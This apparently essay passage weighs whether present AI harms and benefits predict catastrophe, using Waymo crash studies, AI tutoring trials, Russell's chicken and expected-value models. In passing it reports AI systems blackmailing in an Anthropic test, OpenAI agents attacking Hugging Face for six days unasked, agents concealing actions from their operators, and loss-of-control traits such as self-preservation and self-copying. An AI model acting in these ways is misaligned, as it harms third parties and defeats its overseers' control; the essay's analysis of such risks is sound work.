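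Present harms are more useful here, because they are evidence about how fast people correct problems. Anthropic took about five months to eliminate blackmail in its original test. Lawyers have been citing AI-invented cases in court filings since 2023, despite punishment and ridicule. A record of how long each kind of harm lasted after people first noticed it would bear directly on whether corrections can keep pace with AI. Unlike an incident count, it would also provide some evidence about institutions that will still exist if AI changes fundamentally.

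### When reassuring trends fail

People who think the danger is exaggerated extrapolate too. In a July 2025 video, transcribed in Learning Library's *Calming the AI Doom Narrative*, the commentator Nate B. Jones says that two years after ChatGPT we can see "the trend lines of risk," and that they aren't developing as the pessimists suggest. OpenAI's new agent worked for a few minutes at a time, and other agents could manage an hour or two, occasionally three or four, on narrow tasks that a person had set.

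Jones also argues that when a new ability has suddenly appeared in language models, there were signs of it beforehand. For example, machines had been translating badly for years before models became good at it. He sees no such signs of long-range planning or independent goals, so he doubts that either will appear just because models get bigger.

A year later, OpenAI's agents spent six days attacking Hugging Face, although no one had asked them to. By November 2026 the time horizon METR measures had reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Jones was still right that a person had started the work, and that doing well on a narrow task is very different from doing a whole job.

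His main mistake was to describe a level as a trend. Agents worked for a few hours in July 2025, but that figure doesn't show the direction of change, which was already steeply upward. The early signs he wanted were also available. Lynch, Wright and colleagues had published their blackmail experiment a month before the video. The experiment was contrived, but early signs are usually weak or artificial versions of the real thing.

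El Louadi's paper, dated November 30, 2025, argues from a lack of evidence. Sixty years after Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, no AI had shown sustained self-improvement or strategic awareness of its own, and capabilities had grown without a visible turning point. El Louadi anticipates the reply that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence, and argues that such a long absence should make us more skeptical.

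That is correct in principle. If an event was likely to have happened by now under a theory, its absence counts against that theory. But Good's theory predicts runaway improvement only once machines are better than people at designing machines, so we would expect decades without it on either view. If its absence so far had a probability of 0.97 on the dangerous path and 1 on the safe one, a 5% estimate that we are on the dangerous path would fall to about 4.9%.

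El Louadi also points to a falling return on investment. Yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But the best models were already near 90 on MMLU, and gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum of 100, even if the models are improving faster than before.

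Developments by 2026 also weaken the rest of the argument. Agents that conceal what they've done from the company running them have at least a crude form of strategic awareness. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, which is much closer to the runaway loop that Good described, though still short of it. Capability growth has also sped up. A participant in the discussion of Barak's post put the growth of METR's time horizon at about fourfold a year, and by November 2026 it was roughly tenfold a year. El Louadi concedes that data through 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

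Jones and El Louadi might well have been right to consider extinction unlikely, but the particular observations they found comforting stopped being true in less than a year. Both gave a reason to expect the limits to hold. Jones doubted that a system built to predict the next piece of text could develop long-term intentions, even with memory and tools added, and El Louadi argued that people control the goals and methods of training at every stage. But neither reason implied how much such systems could do before they reached a limit. People who extrapolate from today's harms have the same problem if their explanation of what causes those harms doesn't imply how large they could become.

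### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to decide what to do before anyone settles these questions. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may come first.

Conclusive data may never be available for some risks. Uuk and colleagues looked for evidence on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and an AI's ability to copy itself elsewhere. They judge loss of control overall to be "weakly plausible," a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. None of the 19 studies they reviewed gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use. They argue that a realistic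 test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly. If so, a government that requires such a test before acting would never act.

A simple model shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that precautions cost 1 unit, a catastrophe costs 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 5% if nobody does anything. Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, a clear warning comes early enough for precautions to work. Then:

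expected cost of waiting = 0.05 × [(1 − q) × 100 + q × 1]

If precautions taken now would certainly work, acting now costs 1 unit, and waiting costs less only if q is above about 81%. But if early precautions have only a 50% chance of working, because nobody yet knows what to guard against, acting now has an expected cost of 3.5 units, and waiting costs less if q is above about 30%.

If the losses from the catastrophe would be thousands of times those from the precautions, the losses from the precautions hardly affect the decision. Waiting is then better only if a timely warning is more likely than early precautions are to work. Barak's view implies that q, the probability of a timely warning, is fairly high, and Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that it is close to zero. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, including what will happen before the first superhuman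 system, and q depends largely on the answer to that one.

The model also ignores that governments can act early and revise the measures as they learn. This is usually better than either choice in the model, as long as the early measures are easy to change.

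## What present benefits do and do not show

Critics object that the trend-line argument selects its evidence. A line plotted only from the frauds, wrongful arrests and deleted files that AI has caused will point toward disaster. But AI also does a lot of good, and a line plotted from its benefits minus its harms might point upward. Incident databases can't show which way that line points, because they don't record benefits such as a driverless car braking in time for a cyclist.

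The complaint is fair against anyone who says that AI is making the world worse, since that claim depends on weighing harms against benefits. It has less force against someone who says only that present harms make a catastrophe more likely, because a benefit in one area doesn't cancel evidence of danger in another. Still, benefits are part of the record, and researchers have now measured a few of them well.

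### Driverless cars

The best-measured benefit is probably the safety of Waymo's driverless taxis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with rates of police-reported crashes by human drivers. The human rates are matched to the same places and the same types of road and vehicle. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common. The study is peer-reviewed, but most of the team works for Waymo, so outside confirmation matters.

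In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, published a study of crashes involving driverless cars. Companies have to report even trivial bumps involving these cars, but people seldom call the police about such bumps. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that only 22% were likely to have been reported to the police, according to Carrier Management (2026). Of that 22%, 64 crashes involved Waymo cars driving themselves without supervision, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 200 such crashes over that distance, so Waymo's rate per mile was 68% lower.

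Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than that of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the advantage varied a lot by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, and that Waymo's rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human one, though the sample was small. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale."

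Waymo has since reported 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). At the national rate, crashes by human drivers would have killed three or four people over that distance, too few for a precise comparison of deaths.

Crash rates per mile also don't measure the danger of a failure that affects many cars at once. Human drivers make mistakes separately, but Waymo's cars share software, so one bad update or successful hack could affect much of the fleet on the same day. Even in this case, the best measured, there is strong evidence of a benefit but little evidence about rare disasters.

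### AI tutors

In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicted that every child would have an endlessly patient AI tutor. The results of the randomized trials published in 2026 are much less uniform.

The most encouraging school result comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. For eight weeks, half the classrooms used the company's AI tutor in about half their lessons. Teachers planned each lesson, and students used the tutor in pairs. An outside firm wrote the tests. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be tiny or nearly twice as large. Students already good at mathematics gained most.

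Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in mathematics practiced on Khan Academy, a learning website, with its AI tutor available beside each exercise. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what other research finds for Khan Academy without the AI. The tutor probably added little because students hardly used it. The median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake.

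In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a negative effect on grades at the University of Maryland. They randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 students, to have an AI tutor on their course websites or not. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor. Across all the courses, they were 0.29 standard deviations lower, but the evidence for this difference was weaker.

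That loss is hard to explain by use of the tutor alone. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor. If the whole loss came from them, each would have had to fall by roughly 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Perhaps having an official chatbot led students to use other AI tools more freely. But with only 30 instructors, chance differences between them could also explain much of the result.

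A larger university trial, by contrast, found that AI improved learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own AI aids, from role-playing exercises to coaches that ask questions before giving answers. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, randomly assigned to start at once or a term later. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers compared classes and by 0.32 when they compared students. They found no change in engagement or satisfaction.

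The results range from a loss of 0.37 to a gain of 0.32, and an average would not describe any of the four programs. In both clearly positive trials, teachers built lessons around the AI. Most of the instructors in Maryland left the chatbot in its default mode, which simply answers questions.

### Why nobody has a net total

The effect of AI tutors alone depends heavily on who runs the class, so an accepted estimate of AI's overall effect is a long way off. One obstacle is that benefits and harms have no common unit. Economists can put a dollar value on a death avoided, but people don't agree on how many avoided crashes make up for one family wrongly accused of fraud. Recommendation systems give billions of people some enjoyment every day and draw a few of them into extreme beliefs, and reasonable people will weigh those effects very differently.

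Every benefit must also be compared with what would have happened otherwise. A Waymo passenger might otherwise have driven or taken a bus, which is safer than a car. In Tennessee, a company that credited the whole gain to its AI tutor would have included gains that ordinary practice software also produces.

Harms and benefits are also recorded differently. Journalists look for harms, while many benefits become public because a company paid to measure them. There is probably no public record when a chatbot persuades someone to see a doctor in time, or when an algorithm rejects a good job applicant. Even a complete total would not show who gains and who loses. In Maryland, the estimated loss for first-generation students, whose parents hadn't been to college, was more than twice that of their classmates.

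The critics are right that a list of harms leaves out the benefits, but they haven't weighed the two either. AI may well have done more good than harm so far. To assess the argument about catastrophe, we can grant that it has and ask what would follow.

### The argument from a good record

Some optimists reverse the trend-line argument, saying that AI has done more good than harm and so will probably continue to. Andreessen comes close to this when he argues that human intelligence has improved almost everything about life over thousands of years and that AI has already begun to extend it. In the video transcribed by Learning Library, the commentator Nate B. Jones points to nuclear power, DNA research and airplanes, which all carry some risk of disaster. He argues that people learned to manage that risk and the technologies proved worth having, and he sees no reason why language models should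 be different.

Bertrand Russell illustrated the weakness of such reasoning in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) with the example of a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. Russell concluded that the chicken would have benefited from "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature."

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's standard rule for estimating a chance from a run of successes shows how badly this reasoning can fail. After n successes in a row, the rule gives the next one a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). A chicken that had been fed 50 times would be about 98% sure of being fed again. Its confidence would rise every day and be highest on the morning it dies. Bostrom's story of an AI that behaves better and better until its release follows the same pattern.

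More days of data wouldn't have helped the chicken, which needed to know why the farmer was feeding it. A farmer who is fattening a chicken feeds it as reliably as one who keeps it as a pet, so the likelihood ratio of each feeding is 1.

AI's present benefits are also weak evidence about future catastrophe, because companies would sell products that people find useful whether AI was on a safe path or a dangerous one. Suppose a record of net benefit has a probability of 0.95 on the safe path and 0.9 on the dangerous one. Seeing that record would lower a 5% estimate of danger only to about 4.7%. Humanity's survival through earlier inventions is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would be around to study a history that ended in human extinction.

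A good record is still evidence of safety when the danger would have left signs in it. An airline that has flown for 30 years without a crash is probably safer than one that has had three crashes, because bad maintenance would have shown up by now.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a better case for optimism in *AI is easy to control* (2023), because they argue from how AI works. Developers can inspect and adjust every number inside a model, try it in thousands of invented situations, and reward or penalize exactly the behavior they choose, which nobody can do with an employee or a child. Pope and Belrose also argue that models learn human values early, because human writing is full of them. They put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at around 1%.

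Pope and Belrose's argument can fail too. Someone can read a number without knowing what it does, and OpenAI had all this access to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But Pope and Belrose at least give a cause that might persist, and their argument can be checked against evidence. The disappearance of blackmail from Anthropic's original test modestly supports it, while the Hugging Face attack counts against it.

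Anyone who uses the chicken example against optimists has to explain why inferring catastrophe from present harms is more reliable than inferring safety from present benefits, and a preference for bad news over good doesn't explain it. A chicken that predicted its death because the other hens pecked it would have been right by accident.

A good explanation of why present harms point to future catastrophe has to be about particular harms. There is a good explanation for the Hugging Face attack, which surprised many people and completed some of the steps toward a takeover, but not for a biased health-care algorithm. If pessimists don't accept millions of satisfied customers as evidence that future AI will be safe, they can't predict extinction from a thousand deepfake frauds.

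### Keeping benefit and danger apart

A simple formula shows why people should assess benefits and catastrophic risk separately before combining them. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, B the benefit if there is none, and L the loss if there is one. Then:

expected value = (1 − p) × B − p × L

Suppose B is 10, L is 1,000 and p is 1%. The expected value is 9.9 − 10, or −0.1, so going ahead is slightly worse than not. If AI turns out to be twice as useful as expected, B is 20 and the expected value is 19.8 − 10, or +9.8. Going ahead is now better than not, even though p and L haven't changed.

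Someone who hears only the totals might think AI had become safer. They could also make the opposite mistake. If a study finds that AI tutors are useless, B falls and the total gets worse, but the study is no reason to expect a catastrophe.

The formula also gives the highest risk worth taking, which is B ÷ (B + L). This is about 1% when B is 10 and about 2% when B is 20, so doubling the benefit roughly doubles the risk one could justify. Two people who agree about p can still disagree about whether to build AI because they expect different benefits. They can also agree that AI is worth building even if one thinks it is far more dangerous than the other does.

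### How much risk the benefits could justify

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked out a fuller version of this trade-off. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a small risk, δ, of human extinction. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should therefore stop using the AI when

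value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ δ

In the United States today, a year of life is usually valued at around $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is around $40,000, so the left side is about 6. If δ is 1%, the right side is 10, so people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

When people should stop depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, however rich they already are. People should then stop after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, well-being can't rise above a certain level, however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer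 and the accumulated risk is 4%.

With δ at 2% instead of 1%, the right side is 5, which is already below 6, so people should never turn the AI on, whichever of these values γ has. Jones says he made up both risks for illustration. But an error of one percentage point in the yearly risk can change the best choice from using the AI for 40 years to never using it, so the benefits alone don't settle the matter. Published estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two.

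In a second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting in four cases. AI either raises growth from 2% to 10% a year or makes consumption infinite immediately, and it either leaves death rates unchanged or halves them, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
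|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

For people with a γ of 2 or 3, infinite wealth justifies hardly more risk than fast growth does, because they are already near the limit of how much wealth can improve their well-being. Longer lives justify much more risk. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units," since both change a person's chance of being alive.

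Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the risk people should accept from AI. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls, because more is at stake. If AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. That result is as much a reason to doubt the model as to be impressed by the benefit.

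Jones acknowledges his model's limits. It treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, though many people think the second is much worse. It also leaves out the options of spending money on safety and waiting until the risk is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a later summary and extension of the model, considers a pause. In its corrected calculations from August 2025, some delay is best under certain assumptions.

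Each percentage in the table, such as 26.5%, is the highest risk that a certain kind of person should accept for a certain benefit. It isn't an estimate of how dangerous AI is, and the model can't produce one.

### When benefits do change the risk

B and p are separate quantities, but the same development can affect both, most clearly when a system proves reliable in use. If a system has done a job n times without a disaster, and each time was a real and independent opportunity for one, we can be 95% confident that the chance per use is below about 3 ÷ n. A chatbot correcting someone's grammar doesn't add to n, because it isn't a real opportunity for a disaster. After a million uses that do count, the limit is about 3 in a million. That is useful evidence about an AI that will do the same job under the same conditions, but it isn't enough if the AI will do the job a billion times, since up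 to about 3,000 disasters would still be consistent with the record.

AI can also strengthen defenses. Companies can repair the software flaws they know about, so the jump in reported flaws in July 2026 was not necessarily bad news. If companies repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, the hijacked internet that Amodei fears becomes less likely. Better tools for detecting new diseases could likewise make pandemics less likely. With the original B of 10, cutting p from 1% to 0.5% raises the expected value from −0.1 to about +5, which is about half the gain from doubling B.

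Other benefits raise the risk, because the more useful AI is, the more people depend on it and the harder it becomes to switch off. The tutoring trials contain a small, harmless example. About a quarter of the instructors interviewed by Li and colleagues noticed changes in how students used human help, and one reported fewer emails and visits to office hours. Students can go back to office hours next term, but a hospital that has let its experienced staff go couldn't recover so quickly.

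Useful products also fund the race to build stronger ones. Suppose AI's success doubles the benefit, B, to 20, but the profits attract enough competitors to raise the probability of catastrophe, p, from 1% to 2%. The expected value is 19.6 − 20, or −0.4, which is worse than before the benefits doubled.

Very large benefits may themselves be a warning. Jones points out that AI seems most likely to threaten humanity in the same world where it raises living standards most, because both require great capability. An AI that cured several cancers within a year would be wonderful, but it would also be evidence that AI can do advanced biology with little help. Someone who had thought such systems were decades away should probably raise their estimate of the risk.

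### A loss that ends the benefits

Tristan Harris, who campaigns against addictive recommendation systems, argues that AI's benefits and its catastrophic risks aren't comparable. He says that benefits such as new cancer drugs don't prevent a catastrophe, and that a catastrophe can destroy the world they depend on.

Listing AI's benefits doesn't answer a warning about extinction. But an expected-value comparison already allows for this, because it multiplies the benefits by the chance that no catastrophe happens. To conclude that no benefit could ever justify the risk, one would have to treat the loss from a catastrophe as infinite. Then any chance of catastrophe, even one in a trillion, would outweigh everything else, and the same reasoning would rule out most research in biology. It wouldn't support doing nothing either, since humanity faces pandemics and asteroids without AI and might survive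 them more easily with it.

Optimists reply that giving up AI's benefits also leads to deaths. Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down will kill people it could have saved, and he called such deaths a form of murder. The accusation is excessive, but if the benefits are real, delaying them does harm people. Some people whom human drivers injured this year would be unhurt if driverless cars had spread faster.

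A rough calculation shows how to weigh the two claims against each other. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that advanced AI would halve that number, so a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. If we count only people alive now and treat every death alike, the delay prevents more deaths than it allows when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Counting future generations would usually lower that threshold, and a smaller medical benefit certainly would. Whether a year's delay would reduce the risk by that much depends on how developers used the year.
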